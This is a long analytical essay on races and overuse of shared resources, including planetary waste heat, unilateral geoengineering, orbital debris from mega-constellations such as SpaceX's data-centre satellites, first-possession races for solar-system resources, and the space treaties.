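Some clean energy sources add less waste heat than others. Fusion, like coal, releases heat that would otherwise have stayed locked in the fuel. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, and add heat only because they are darker than the surface they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's idealized case, a perfectly black, perfectly efficient panel adds 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power. Switching everything to such panels would allow less than two further doublings.

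Waste heat is an externality, like the damage from carbon dioxide. An equal share of the planet's 510 TW allowance would be about 64 kilowatts per person, compared with 2.5 kilowatts now. Many people would never want that much. But someone whose goal, on reflection, is to support as many flourishing minds as possible would always have a use for more energy, and a few such people could use most of the allowance.

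A limit on heat therefore gives people with ambitious goals a reason to move industry off the Earth, where its waste heat can radiate into space without warming the planet. They would have plenty of room to grow, because 12,000 TW is only about one part in 30 billion of the Sun's output. Computing is easy to move because its product is information. Balbi and Lingam discuss the alternatives of halting growth in energy use or offsetting the heat by reflecting more sunlight away from the planet.

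### Cooling the planet without permission

People could fairly soon start reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its sulfur formed fine particles in the stratosphere that cooled the planet by about 0.5°C for a year or two. A fleet of specially built high-altitude aircraft could imitate this. Weitzman quotes a rough cost of $8 billion a year to offset the warming expected this century. He concludes that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone if nobody stopped it.

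Deliberate cooling reverses the usual problem with shared resources. When cutting emissions is expensive, people wait for others to do it, and economists call them *free riders*. But whoever wants the most cooling can go ahead with it if it is cheap, and everyone else has to live with the result. Weitzman calls this party the *free driver*. In his model, each country has a preferred amount of cooling. The world gets the largest of these amounts, and countries that want less can't undo it.

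Suppose that five equally populous countries want 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3°C of cooling. Weitzman assumes that too much cooling is worse than too little, and suggests treating it as three times as bad. Each country then loses 0.75 points for every degree of cooling beyond what it wants and 0.25 points for every degree short of it. If the fifth country acts alone and cools the world by 3°C, the combined loss is 6.75 points. With no cooling, the loss would be 1.5 points. The best outcome is 0.5°C of cooling, with a loss of 1.375 points.

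Weitzman shows that, with losses of this form, countries can reach the best outcome by voting if any increase in cooling requires three-quarters of the votes and any decrease requires one quarter. In the example, four of the five countries prefer 0.5°C of cooling to none, so that increase passes. Only three prefer 1°C to 0.5°C, so the increase to 1°C fails. He calls his proposal almost surely naive, because countries have rarely agreed to be bound by international votes. The result also requires that the weight given to too much cooling, relative to too little, be the same for every country.

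Personal AIs would make the problem worse if they allowed many more parties to act. Suppose the amount of cooling each party wants follows a bell curve with an average of 1°C and a standard deviation of 0.5°C. With 20 parties able to act, the one wanting the most cooling would typically want about 1.9°C. With a million, it would want about 3.4°C, even though the average is still 1°C. Better technology might also allow parties to warm the planet back up. Weitzman's model then has no settled outcome, and those who want more cooling and those who want less could spend heavily on cancelling each other's work. For now, a fleet of aircraft is easy to see, and other countries could threaten the free driver with sanctions or force.

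### When everyone means well

The free driver gets what it wants at others' expense. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a similar failure among people who all want what is best for everyone. In one of its examples, twenty countries could each cool the Earth with sulfur particles. Nineteen estimate that this would do more harm than good, but one estimates the opposite and goes ahead.

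The *unilateralist's curse* is the tendency for a harmful project to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning parties can start it. Suppose that a cooling programme would make the world worse off by one unit, and that each party's estimate of its value has an independent random error, which follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one unit. A single party then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the programme is beneficial. The chance that at least one of *N* parties makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^N, or about 50% for four parties and 97% for twenty. The average of their estimates would probably show correctly that the programme is harmful, but it goes ahead if even one party thinks it is beneficial.

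Perfectly impartial values would end overuse in the fishery, but they would not remove the curse, because the parties already share the same goal. Better thinking by each party alone helps only partly. If careful, AI-assisted study halved everyone's typical error, the chance that at least one of twenty parties would make a mistake would fall from 97% to 37%. But if the same AIs enabled 200 parties to act, that chance would rise to 99%.

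Bostrom and colleagues do describe a kind of private reflection that would help. A party can ask how far to trust its estimate if everybody else has judged the project harmful, since only then would its own decision change the outcome. In their calculation, where the project is as likely to be good as bad, each of four parties should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1, not just above zero. Capable AIs could do this calculation well, but they would need to know how many others could act and how independent the others' errors were. If most personal AIs ran on the same few models, they would tend to make the same errors. A lone mistake would then be less likely, but disagreement from the other parties would also be a weaker warning.

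The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers parties who also learn from what others do. If nineteen countries could have acted and haven't, the twentieth has some reason to doubt its own judgment. This works only if the twentieth can tell that the others decided against the project and aren't still preparing. Sharing data and reasoning openly would be more reliable, and personal AIs could make that much easier, but well-informed people sometimes still disagree.

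*The Unilateralist's Curse*, in an earlier version (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), therefore recommends following shared rules even when one thinks they have produced the wrong answer, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A faithful personal AI could follow such a rule only if its principal wanted it to. Even an unselfish principal may not want that if they are sure that cooling would save millions of lives.

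Requiring everyone's consent would create the reverse problem. Armstrong (2016), a philosopher who accepts the argument for the curse, notes that when any one of many parties can block a project, each should raise its estimate of the benefits. If a programme would make the world one unit better off and each of twenty parties had a veto, there would be a 97% chance of at least one wrongly blocking it.

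Weitzman's three-quarters rule does much better in both cases. If each of the twenty parties voted according to its own estimate, they would almost never approve the harmful programme and would approve the beneficial one about 92% of the time. These figures assume that the losing side accepts the result, even though any one party could still launch the aircraft.

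## Earth orbit: debris, crowding and first-come claims

Overuse and racing are visible today in low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 km. S&P Global (2026) counts about 17,000 satellites in orbit, up from 700 at the turn of the century. According to a survey reported by Unmanned Airspace, nearly two-thirds of working satellites belong to Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, and operators launched 4,737 satellites in the twelve months the survey covers.

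Debris far outnumbers working satellites. In its annual survey, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) reported about 40,000 tracked objects, including some 11,000 working satellites. It estimated that more than 1.2 million pieces of debris are larger than 1 cm, which is big enough to wreck a satellite. Tracking networks can follow only a few percent of them.

### How collisions lead to more collisions

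In 1978 two NASA scientists, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, worked out how satellites could surround the Earth with a belt of debris. Their paper, *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites*, treats objects in orbit much like molecules in a gas. Each object sweeps through space at high speed, and its chance of hitting something depends on how densely other objects fill that space. If the number of objects doubles, each one is twice as likely to hit something, and there are twice as many to do the hitting. The number of collisions therefore rises with the square of the density:

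collisions per year = N²σv / (2V)

Here *N* is the number of objects, *V* is the volume they share, *v* is their typical speed relative to one another, and *σ* is the target area that one object presents to another. If 5,000 objects orbit between 750 and 850 km up, with a target area of 4 square metres and a relative speed of 10 km per second, two of them would collide about once every four years. With 10,000 objects, a collision would happen about once a year.

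At 10 km per second, a 1 kg fragment carries about as much energy as 12 kg of TNT. In February 2009, a working Iridium communications satellite and a dead Russian satellite collided about 790 km up. The collision left around 2,000 pieces large enough to track, each of which can hit something else.

Drag from the upper atmosphere gradually removes debris, and it does so much faster at low altitudes. NASA's rule of thumb is that debris below 600 km falls back to Earth within several years. At 800 km it often takes centuries, and above 1,000 km it can take a thousand years or more.

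To see how drag and collisions compete, suppose that each collision in the example adds 100 pieces big enough to shatter another satellite, and that drag removes an average object after *τ* years. If nobody launches anything more, then

change in N per year = 100 × (N / 10,000)² − N / τ

The two terms are equal when *N* is 1,000,000/*τ*. Collisions therefore outpace drag above 200,000 objects if objects last 5 years, and above 10,000 if they last 100 years. The model is crude because it treats fragments and whole satellites alike, but it shows why an altitude that looks fairly empty can be the more dangerous place to leave a dead satellite.

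Some altitudes seem to have passed the threshold already. heise online's *ESA report warns of space debris and overcrowded orbit* quotes the agency as saying that debris would keep increasing even without further launches, because break-ups add fragments faster than drag removes them. But ScienceAlert's *ESA Report Says There's Too Much Junk in Earth Orbit Trunk* says that a runaway cascade has not begun. Both can be true, because growth just above the threshold is slow. In the example with 100-year lifetimes, 12,000 objects would produce a net gain of only 24 in the first year. Despite its name, the cascade could take decades or centuries.

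In February 2024, a NASA research satellite called TIMED and a dead Russian satellite, neither of which could steer, nearly collided, passing less than 10 metres apart. SpaceX said that in December 2025 a satellite newly launched from China came within about 200 metres of a Starlink satellite and that, as far as it knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with the operators of satellites already in orbit.

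### A million data centres

AI is now the main reason for plans to launch far more satellites. An orbital data centre is a satellite that runs onboard computers on solar power. In the right orbit it gets almost constant sunlight, and it needs no local power grid or cooling water.

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of US satellites, to launch up to a million data center satellites. The company described the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can harness the Sun's full power (quoted in FCC, 2026). The FCC approved the plan on 25 November under the name Starmind. Each satellite would span 70 to 75 metres, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026).

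| Plan | Satellites | Altitude | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, second generation | 15,000 | 340–485 km | Approved |
| Starlink, rest of the request | 14,988 | Above 600 km | Decision deferred |
| SpaceX's Starmind | Up to 1,000,000 | Six bands, 500–1,002 km | Approved, with a final debris plan still due for the four higher bands |
| Blue Origin's Project Sunrise | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km | Application pending |

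The FCC approved SpaceX's Starmind without a final debris plan for every orbital band. It accepted the plan for the two bands below 600 km, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), but SpaceX must file a final plan before it uses the four bands that start at 686 km or higher. *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, places 998,240 satellites in those four bands. If that is right, nearly all of the approved satellites still lack a final debris plan.

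Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's plan for one million data center satellites, and the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) lists collisions and failed disposal among the concerns. SpaceX promised to test satellites at lower altitudes before raising them. Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the FCC also ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment lay outside its jurisdiction. A lawful and careful licensing decision can therefore leave out some of the people it harms.

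Rivals want the same orbits. Amazon called SpaceX's application "incomplete, speculative, and unrealistic". Within weeks, Blue Origin, which Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos owns, filed its own application, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Blue Origin Submits Satellite Application for Space-Based Data Centers* (2026). The startup Starcloud filed for 88,000 satellites, according to the data-centre contractor Introl's *The Orbital Data Center Race* (2026). Google has booked a Blue Origin rocket to launch satellites for its Project Suncatcher, according to Jewett's *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (2026).

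Most of these satellites may never fly. Amazon's cloud-computing chief called the idea "just not economical" because launches cost so much. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* says that, at first glance, it is very unlikely that more than about 10% of new data-centre capacity will go into orbit in the next few years. But a company can benefit from filing for a constellation even if it isn't confident that it will build one.

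### Why it pays to file early

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, keeps the world's register of satellite frequencies. A company must apply through its government, which sends the ITU a description of the orbits and frequencies its satellites would use. The filing date largely determines the system's place in the queue. Operators who file later must negotiate with those ahead of them and avoid causing harmful interference. Once governments have settled these technical details, the ITU records the frequencies in its master register. The operator has seven years from the original filing to begin using them.

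The system began with geostationary orbit, 35,786 km above the equator, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and so appears fixed in the sky. Satellites using the same frequencies there must be spaced apart, so a position with a frequency band is a valuable "slot". In 1988 the government of Tonga filed for 16 slots, far more than the country could use. After other operators objected, it kept several and leased them out. The ITU has since reserved some geostationary capacity for every country, including those without satellites, so that latecomers don't find everything taken.

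Low orbits have no comparable reserve. The Outer Space Treaty bars governments from claiming them as territory, and the ITU manages radio interference but not collision risk. A company that fills an altitude band doesn't own it, but anyone who comes later has to steer around its satellites.

Orbital data centres make this kind of possession more important. Many of them would compete for the same "dawn-dusk" orbits, which follow the line between day and night and so stay in sunlight. A place in those orbits could be worth more than a place in the radio queue, because the data centres would communicate mainly by laser, which the ITU doesn't regulate. The FCC also gave Starmind's backup radio links no protection from interference by other authorized users.

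Filing a claim costs little compared with what it might secure. Suppose a filing costs $100,000 and has a 1% chance of securing a position worth $50 million. It is worth $500,000 on average, so a company has a financial reason to file even if it will almost certainly build nothing. RCR Wireless' *A face-off in space* (2026) calls the satellites in such filings "paper satellites". Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021, and China filed for nearly 200,000 in December 2025. AI could make this worse by drafting technical filings for anyone who asks.

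To discourage hoarding, the ITU agreed in 2019 that operators of large constellations must have 10% of their satellites in place two years after the seven-year period ends, half after five years and all of them after seven. On this schedule, SpaceX needs one working Starmind satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. It can therefore keep its permission for a million satellites until 2035 by operating just one. The FCC's usual rule is stricter, requiring half of a constellation within six years and all of it within nine.

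Stricter deadlines reward operators for launching before it makes commercial sense. In January 2026 Amazon asked the FCC for two more years to launch half of its internet constellation. A company in that position can pay for rushed launches or risk losing its rights. A loose deadline can waste some of the orbit's value by leaving claims idle, and a tight one can do so by prompting operators to launch satellites too early.

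### Charging for the use of an orbit

The economist Akhil Rao and his colleagues Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine proposed charging satellite operators for the risk they impose on each other. Their 2020 paper, *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, combines a physical model of satellites and debris with an economic model of the firms that launch them. More satellites and debris lead to more collisions, which reduce the profit from launching, so firms launch less. But they don't count the losses their satellites cause other firms.

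A simplified version shows the mechanism. Firms keep launching until a satellite's revenue just covers the return that investors require and the expected loss from collisions:

R = (r + L)F

*R* is the satellite's yearly revenue, *F* is the cost of building and launching it, *r* is the required return, and *L* is the chance that a collision destroys it in a given year. If a satellite costs $1 million, investors require a 10% return and yearly revenue is $120,000, firms stop launching when *L* reaches 2%.

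Suppose *L* rises by one percentage point for every 10,000 satellites. Firms then launch 20,000, and the industry earns no surplus. With 10,000 satellites, each would earn $10,000 a year above its costs, or $100 million in total, which is the most the industry can make. As in the fishery with very many users, free entry leads to twice the best level of use. A fee of $10,000 per satellite per year would reduce the number to 10,000, because it equals the expected damage that one more satellite would do to the other 10,000.

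Rao, Burgess and Kaffine's full model also accounts for debris that outlasts the satellites. Their best fee rises by 14% a year and reaches about $235,000 per satellite per year in 2040. They estimate this fee would raise the industry's long-run value from around $600 billion to around $3 trillion by 2040.

The exact figures are less certain than the mechanism. The model predates plans for a million satellites, and at that number an annual fee of $235,000 each would total $235 billion a year. It also assumes many competing firms. A company that owned most of the satellites would already bear much of the damage from crowding, so the right fee for it would be lower. The fee must also be the same everywhere, or operators could avoid it by getting licences in a country that doesn't charge.

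### Disposal rules, caps and permits

No government yet charges operators for the collision risk they impose on others. Governments' most widely adopted remedy is to limit how long dead hardware may stay in orbit. The older international guideline was 25 years, and the FCC now normally requires satellites in low orbit to re-enter within five years of finishing their work. According to ESA figures quoted by heise online, around 90% of rocket bodies in low orbit meet the 25-year limit and around 80% meet the five-year one.

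A very large constellation would need much better compliance. If 1% of a million satellites failed before they could leave orbit, they would add 10,000 dead satellites. ESA's *Space Environment Statistics* (2025) implies that about 2,600 were in orbit in May 2025. SpaceX wants permission to send some of Starmind's higher satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead of bringing them down. The FCC found SpaceX's evidence insufficient and deferred the request.

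Disposing of satellites by re-entry also shifts some of the burden to the atmosphere. Starlink satellites are designed to last about five years. If Starmind's lasted as long, maintaining a million of them would require burning up about 550 a day. Scientists don't yet know how much the metal particles from that many re-entries would harm the upper atmosphere.

NASA researchers Liou, Johnson and Hill calculated in 2010 that removing five large pieces of old debris a year could stabilize the amount of debris in low orbit, if 90% of new hardware followed the disposal guidelines. But they assumed launches would follow the pattern of earlier years. Rao, Burgess and Kaffine found that removal sometimes increases the economic damage, because a cleaner orbit attracts more launches. This resembles the rebound effect from more efficient factories.

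A cap limits the number of satellites directly. The FCC has put something like a temporary cap on Starlink's second generation. It approved 7,500 more satellites in January 2026, bringing the total to 15,000, but SatNews (2026) reports that the agency deferred the other 14,988, which SpaceX wanted to place above 600 km. Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites* explains that the FCC wanted to see how the new satellites performed first. No cap yet covers all operators' satellites together, and the FCC has no authority over a Chinese constellation that doesn't serve the United States.

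With tradable permits, governments would cap the total use of orbit and let operators buy and sell shares of it, so that orbital space went to those who could earn the most from it. Nobody has adopted such a scheme for orbit. Its success would depend heavily on who received the first permits. If governments gave them to existing satellite operators, companies would have a reason to launch as many satellites as they could before the scheme began. An auction would avoid that race, though countries without a space industry might object to the sale of something they regard as partly theirs.

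### What automated avoidance leaves unsolved

Satellites already avoid many collisions without waiting for a person to decide. SpaceX reported 144,404 avoidance manoeuvres by Starlink satellites in the six months to May 2025, or about 800 a day. Better AI could also help operators coordinate. In September 2019 ESA had to move its Aeolus weather satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite after a fault in SpaceX's alert system kept staff from seeing a warning that the collision risk was rising. Two AIs could have exchanged the data and agreed within seconds which satellite should move.

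Even excellent software can't steer a dead satellite or avoid a fragment that no sensor has detected. Relying on software to prevent collisions also makes safety in orbit depend on everything continuing to work. In *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025), the astronomer Sarah Thiele and her colleagues estimated that if all satellites lost the ability to manoeuvre, a collision could be expected within days, compared with months in 2018.

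Automation also leaves the incentive to launch unchanged. In the example with $1 million satellites, suppose that AI halves the risk of collision at any given level of crowding. Firms will then launch 40,000 satellites instead of 20,000, which brings the risk back to 2% and the surplus back to zero. The improvement doubles what a well-managed industry could earn, to $200 million a year, but free entry eliminates that gain.

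Cheaper satellites could make collisions more common. If AI halved the cost of a satellite to $500,000 and revenue stayed the same, firms would keep launching until each satellite had a 14% chance of being destroyed each year. Firms have less reason to protect a satellite that is cheap to replace, but its fragments are just as dangerous to everyone else. In practice, revenue would fall as more satellites competed for customers, so firms would stop adding satellites before the risk got that high.

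SpaceX has a strong reason to keep low orbit usable because so many of the satellites there are its own. It asked the FCC for permission to lower satellites from around 530 km to around 480 km, where dead ones would fall out of orbit sooner. A million people whose AIs each ran one small satellite would each have almost no such incentive. Concentrated ownership therefore reduces overuse, but the prospect of becoming the dominant owner gives every company a stronger reason to race.

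## The race to claim unowned resources in the solar system

Under the Homestead Act of 1862, settlers in the American West could get 160 acres of public land almost free if they lived on it and farmed it for five years. The economists Terry Anderson and Peter Hill argued in *The Race for Property Rights* (1990) that such land could cost settlers about as much as it was worth. A plot far from a railway might lose money for years before it earned any, but a family that waited for the railway would find someone else living there. Families therefore settled early and accepted the losses to secure the land.

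Economists call a rule that makes the first arrival the owner *first possession*. When people compete under this rule, their effort can use up the value of what they are competing for, which is called *rent dissipation*. The flatmates, for example, lost some sleep by using this rule for their hot-water tank. The economist Dean Lueck worked out the theory of first possession in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (1995). The rule also has advantages, since nobody has to decide who deserves a resource or what it is worth, and the owner has a reason to look after it.

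### Arriving too soon

Suppose a mine on an asteroid would cost $10 billion to set up. It would earn little at first, because few customers in space need metal or water, but its profit would grow by 3% a year. Investors require a return of 5%. Someone who already owned the asteroid would wait to build the mine until it could earn $500 million a year, which is 5% of $10 billion. Its future profits would then be worth $25 billion, so the mine would be worth $15 billion more than it cost.

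If the asteroid belongs to whoever gets there first, waiting that long is a mistake. A rival could set up a mine a year earlier and still make almost $15 billion, and another could go a year before that. The gain from going earlier runs out at the date when the yearly profit is only $200 million, because future profits are then worth $10 billion, the same as the cost of the mine. At 3% growth, that date is about 30 years before the best one. The winner makes no net gain, and the whole loss comes from starting too early, since nobody has fought or built a faster rocket.

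In general, let *r* be the return that investors require, *g* the growth in yearly profit and *C* the cost of the claim. An owner waits until the yearly profit reaches *rC*, while racers go when it reaches *(r − g)C*. The race brings the claim forward by

ln(r / (r − g)) / g years

Lueck showed that the loss is smaller when claimants are unequal. If one company could set up the mine for $8 billion and everyone else needed $10 billion, it could wait until just before the others would break even, and it would keep $2 billion. If its rivals needed $20 billion or more, it could wait for the best date without worrying about them.

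Capable personal AIs could remove this protection by giving everyone the same excellent engineering. Spreading technology evenly has many benefits, but when the first to possess a resource owns it, more evenly matched claimants waste more of its value in the race to claim it.

### Two players and an unclaimed galaxy

People can also race by spending more, without moving any sooner. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, described a simple case in an online exchange with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each decides how much of its own half to use up on colonizing the second galaxy, and gets a share of that galaxy in proportion to its spending. If the players spend *cA* and *cB*, player A ends up with

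U = (0.5 − cA) + cA / (cA + cB)

The first part is what A has left at home and the rest is its share of the new galaxy. Each extra unit of spending costs A one unit and adds *cB/(cA + cB)²* to its share, so A stops when

cB / (cA + cB)² = 1

Player B faces the same condition with the letters swapped, so both spend the same amount, *c*. The condition becomes *c/(2c)² = 1*, which gives *c* = 0.25. Each player spends half of what it owned and ends with 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 of a galaxy. If both had spent almost nothing, they would still have split the second galaxy equally and ended with nearly 1 each.

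A player can't avoid the loss by being the only one to hold back. If A spent nothing while B spent 0.25, B would take the whole second galaxy and A would be left with 0.5.

Dai's example has two players, but the same algebra works for any number *n*. Each player's condition is *(n − 1)c/(nc)² = 1*, so each spends *(n − 1)/n²* of the prize, and together they spend *(n − 1)/n* of it.

| Players | Share of the prize they spend competing | Share they keep |
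|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |

If a million players started with equal shares of the first galaxy, they would use up nearly all of it competing for the second. They would end up with about one galaxy between them, the same as they started with.

These figures assume that extra spending wins a substantially larger share. Suppose A's share is *cA^m/(cA^m + cB^m)*, where a smaller *m* means that spending counts for less. Two players then spend a combined *m/2* of the prize. When *m* is 1, as in Dai's version, a player who doubles its spending against an equal rival raises its share from 50% to 67%. When *m* is 0.2, doubling raises the share only to 53%, and the two players waste 10% of the prize instead of half. Greenblatt suspects that spending would count for little in a real race between galaxies, because he thinks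 a very small fraction of a civilization's resources could send out huge numbers of probes at close to the maximum speed.

The model also assumes that the players start on equal terms, but in practice one of them might already be there. If A were already there and B had to spend nine times as much to have the same effect, A would take 90% of the prize, and their combined spending would fall from 50% of the prize to 18%. A strong defender's advantage therefore reduces spending once someone is there, but it also makes being there worth far more, which gives the players a reason to race earlier.

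Both players would sign an agreement to spend almost nothing. But if one kept to it, the other could take most of the galaxy by spending slightly more, so neither can rely on the agreement unless someone enforces it. They wouldn't need an agreement if they shared an agent-neutral goal and trusted each other's judgment.

Finally, some competitive spending has lasting benefits, although the model treats all of it as waste. Fuel burned to overtake a rival is wasted, but homesteaders who came too early still built farms, and competition between rocket companies has made launches cheaper for everyone.

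### From Earth's sunlight to the Sun's

The largest unclaimed resource nearby is the Sun's output. At the Earth's distance *D* from the Sun, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area *4πD²*. The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area *πR²*. The Sun therefore emits *4(D/R)²* times the power that reaches the Earth. Since *D* is about 23,500 times *R*, this ratio is about 2.2 billion. Nearly all of the Sun's power goes past the planets and out into space.

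The philosopher Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, argues that a country or company could use the solar system's resources to make a temporary technological lead permanent. With a billion times more energy than the sunlight that falls on Earth, it could outgrow its rivals and dominate them without fighting. He would like to delay the large-scale use of space resources, partly because nobody yet knows how people should share them.

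The argument depends on self-replicating industry: machines that mine asteroids or planets and use the material to build solar collectors and more machines. Such an industry would grow exponentially until it ran short of material or sunlight. *Eternity in Six Hours* (Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, 2013) estimates that it could take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors in about 31 years, mining most of the material in the last four.

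Under exponential growth, the value of a lead depends on how long industry takes to double. Suppose two countries start with space industries of the same size and grow at the same rate, but one starts a year earlier. If the leader is *L* doublings ahead when they run out of room, it holds *2^L/(2^L + 1)* of the total.

| Time to double | Leader's share after a one-year head start |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 53% |
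| 1 year | 67% |
| 1 month | 99.98% |

Nobody knows which row is most accurate, because nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock. Modern factories rely on thousands of suppliers, and the hardest parts to make, such as computer chips, could slow everything else. Capable AI might greatly shorten the doubling time by designing simpler machines and running them without people. It could also help the follower catch up by copying whatever worked for the leader.

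Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, August 2025) treats as a key uncertainty whether a country with 60% of the world's economy could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources. If it could not, he thinks space would let an already dominant country lock in its position but would not make a country dominant. In the simple growth model, a country that began with 60% of the industry and grew no faster than the others would keep 60%. It would reach 90% only if it also started about 2.6 doublings earlier, a head start of 13 years if industry doubled every five years but less than three months if it doubled every month.

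Other countries would probably intervene. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it reached very advanced AI years ahead of them, or perhaps only months ahead, provided the rest of the world neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong trade embargo. A country that expected to be left behind for good would have an unusually strong reason to attack or impose an embargo.

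An owner who claimed a large share of the Sun's output might find it hard to keep. Collectors that orbit closer to the Sun cast shadows on those farther out, so latecomers could take the first owner's light without touching its equipment. The owner might respond by building even closer. The contest would then push everyone inward until the heat damaged their machines, although they could all have collected the same light from a safe distance.

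The contest model also gives a different result here because the prize is so much larger than what anyone owns now. If two players each owned half of the Earth's energy supply and competed for 2.2 billion times as much, spending another unit would always gain a player far more than one unit, so both would spend everything they had. The waste would be less than a billionth of the prize, but it would include everything the two players owned on Earth.

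Most principals are unlikely to go that far, because the model assumes that twice as much energy is always twice as good, which is probably not true for them. But the few whose goals do scale with resources might consider the trade worthwhile, and everyone else would have to live with the effects on the Earth. The waste could also grow during the race, because players could use the resources they had already captured to capture more.

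### Whether a lead in rockets could keep others out

The first machines would have to leave the Earth on rockets, and one company, SpaceX, launches most of them. It carries out five of every six American launches, according to *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The think tank ITIF (2026) counts 321 launches worldwide in 2025, which carried 3,194 tons of satellites. SpaceX designed its new rocket, Starship, to carry at least 150 tonnes per flight, so about 21 flights could match that total.

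Forethought's May 2026 report on orbital data centres estimates that Starship's closest competitors are three to five years behind. Even in its slower scenario, 18 Starships make 1,095 flights in 2031 and could lift about 164,000 tonnes, roughly 50 times what the whole world launched in 2025. If all other rockets together lifted as much in 2031 as the world did in 2025, Starship would carry 98% of the total.

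That scenario requires SpaceX to reuse the whole rocket quickly and cheaply. As of early 2026, it had reflown the lower stage but not the upper one, whose heat shield has to survive re-entry. Forethought estimates that launches cost about $1,500 per kilogram now and would cost about $93 per kilogram if each stage flew ten times. A commenter on Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* gave less than a 5% chance that costs will fall to $100 per kilogram or that Starship will fly daily by 2032.

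Demand is also disputed. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, says questions remain about how to cool large data centres in space, while Forethought expects cooling to make up only 2% to 5% of their cost. If the data centres prove impractical, SpaceX will have less reason to build hundreds of rockets, and a race for the rest of the solar system will probably start later.

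Cheap launches could also bring in many more claimants. At $100 per kilogram, sending a one-tonne machine into low Earth orbit would cost $100,000. If a machine that small could reach an asteroid and start copying itself there, millions of people could afford to launch one, and *n* in the race would be very large. But a self-replicating factory might weigh far more than a tonne, which would confine the race to a few governments and companies.

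A country that dominates space launch might try to stop others from following. In a November 2026 podcast episode from Forethought (2026), Davidson and the physicist Avi Parrack discuss why Starship could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity and whether the country could use this lead to "pull up the ladder". They also discuss how rivals might fight back with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. They consider advantages of being first, including more chances to learn from failure and the use of material already in space. Using that material could matter most, because a country that builds its machines from asteroids no longer depends on how much its rockets can lift.

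Someone could try to block rivals by filling low orbit with debris. In *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough note, Fin Moorhouse estimates that a rocket passing through low orbit today has about a one in two million chance of a fatal collision, because it is there for only about eight minutes. Even if a severe cascade of accidental collisions made the passage 500,000 times as dangerous, 78% of rockets would get through. Each successful launch would cost about 28% more, so leaving Earth would be expensive but still practical.

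Deliberate debris could do more harm. By Moorhouse's figures, about 5,900 tonnes of one-millimetre fragments, or nearly 40 Starship loads, would hit each unshielded rocket once on average. But he expects shielding to stop much of this, and the attacker would have to keep replacing debris as it fell back to Earth. The attacker could hardly launch that much in secret, and the debris would damage everyone's satellites. In a discussion with readers of *Could space debris block access to outer space*, Moorhouse said he now considers debris much less important than he did before studying it, but that other ways of blocking launches might work much better.

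### What space law settles

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, bars governments from claiming asteroids, planets or orbits as territory. *Star Wars*, a Common Wealth essay that argues for keeping space as a commons, quotes the treaty's ban on "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation". The treaty also guarantees every country free access to all areas of celestial bodies and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

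The treaty doesn't say whether a company may own what it digs up. Supporters of private ownership often compare space with the high seas, which no country owns but where a crew can sell the fish it catches. Critics reply that taking all the useful material from an asteroid amounts to appropriating the asteroid. Both readings seem possible for a small mine, but neither establishes how much of the Sun's light one company may collect before its use becomes appropriation.

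The United States adopted the first interpretation in its Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015. The act lets American citizens own, use and sell resources they extract in space, and states that the country isn't thereby claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since set up their own licensing systems. *Capitalism and the cosmos* (Brookings Register, 2025) reports that Britain has not, and that Russia and China defend space as common property.

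The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners launched in 2020, repeat that extraction of space resources isn't in itself national appropriation. More than 50 countries have signed, but the accords are not binding, and China and Russia have not joined and are planning a lunar research station together. An opinion article in The Space Review defends this approach, arguing that treaties can change only with the consent of rivals who would never give it.

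The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and extends this to the rest of the solar system. When mining is about to become feasible, its members must set up an international system to manage the resources. Fewer than twenty countries belong to the agreement, and none of them can launch people into space.

| Instrument | Can anyone own a place? | Can a company own what it extracts? | Who has to follow it? |
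|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No country can | Disputed | Its members, including all major space powers |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | No | Yes, under a shared system that doesn't yet exist | Fewer than twenty countries |
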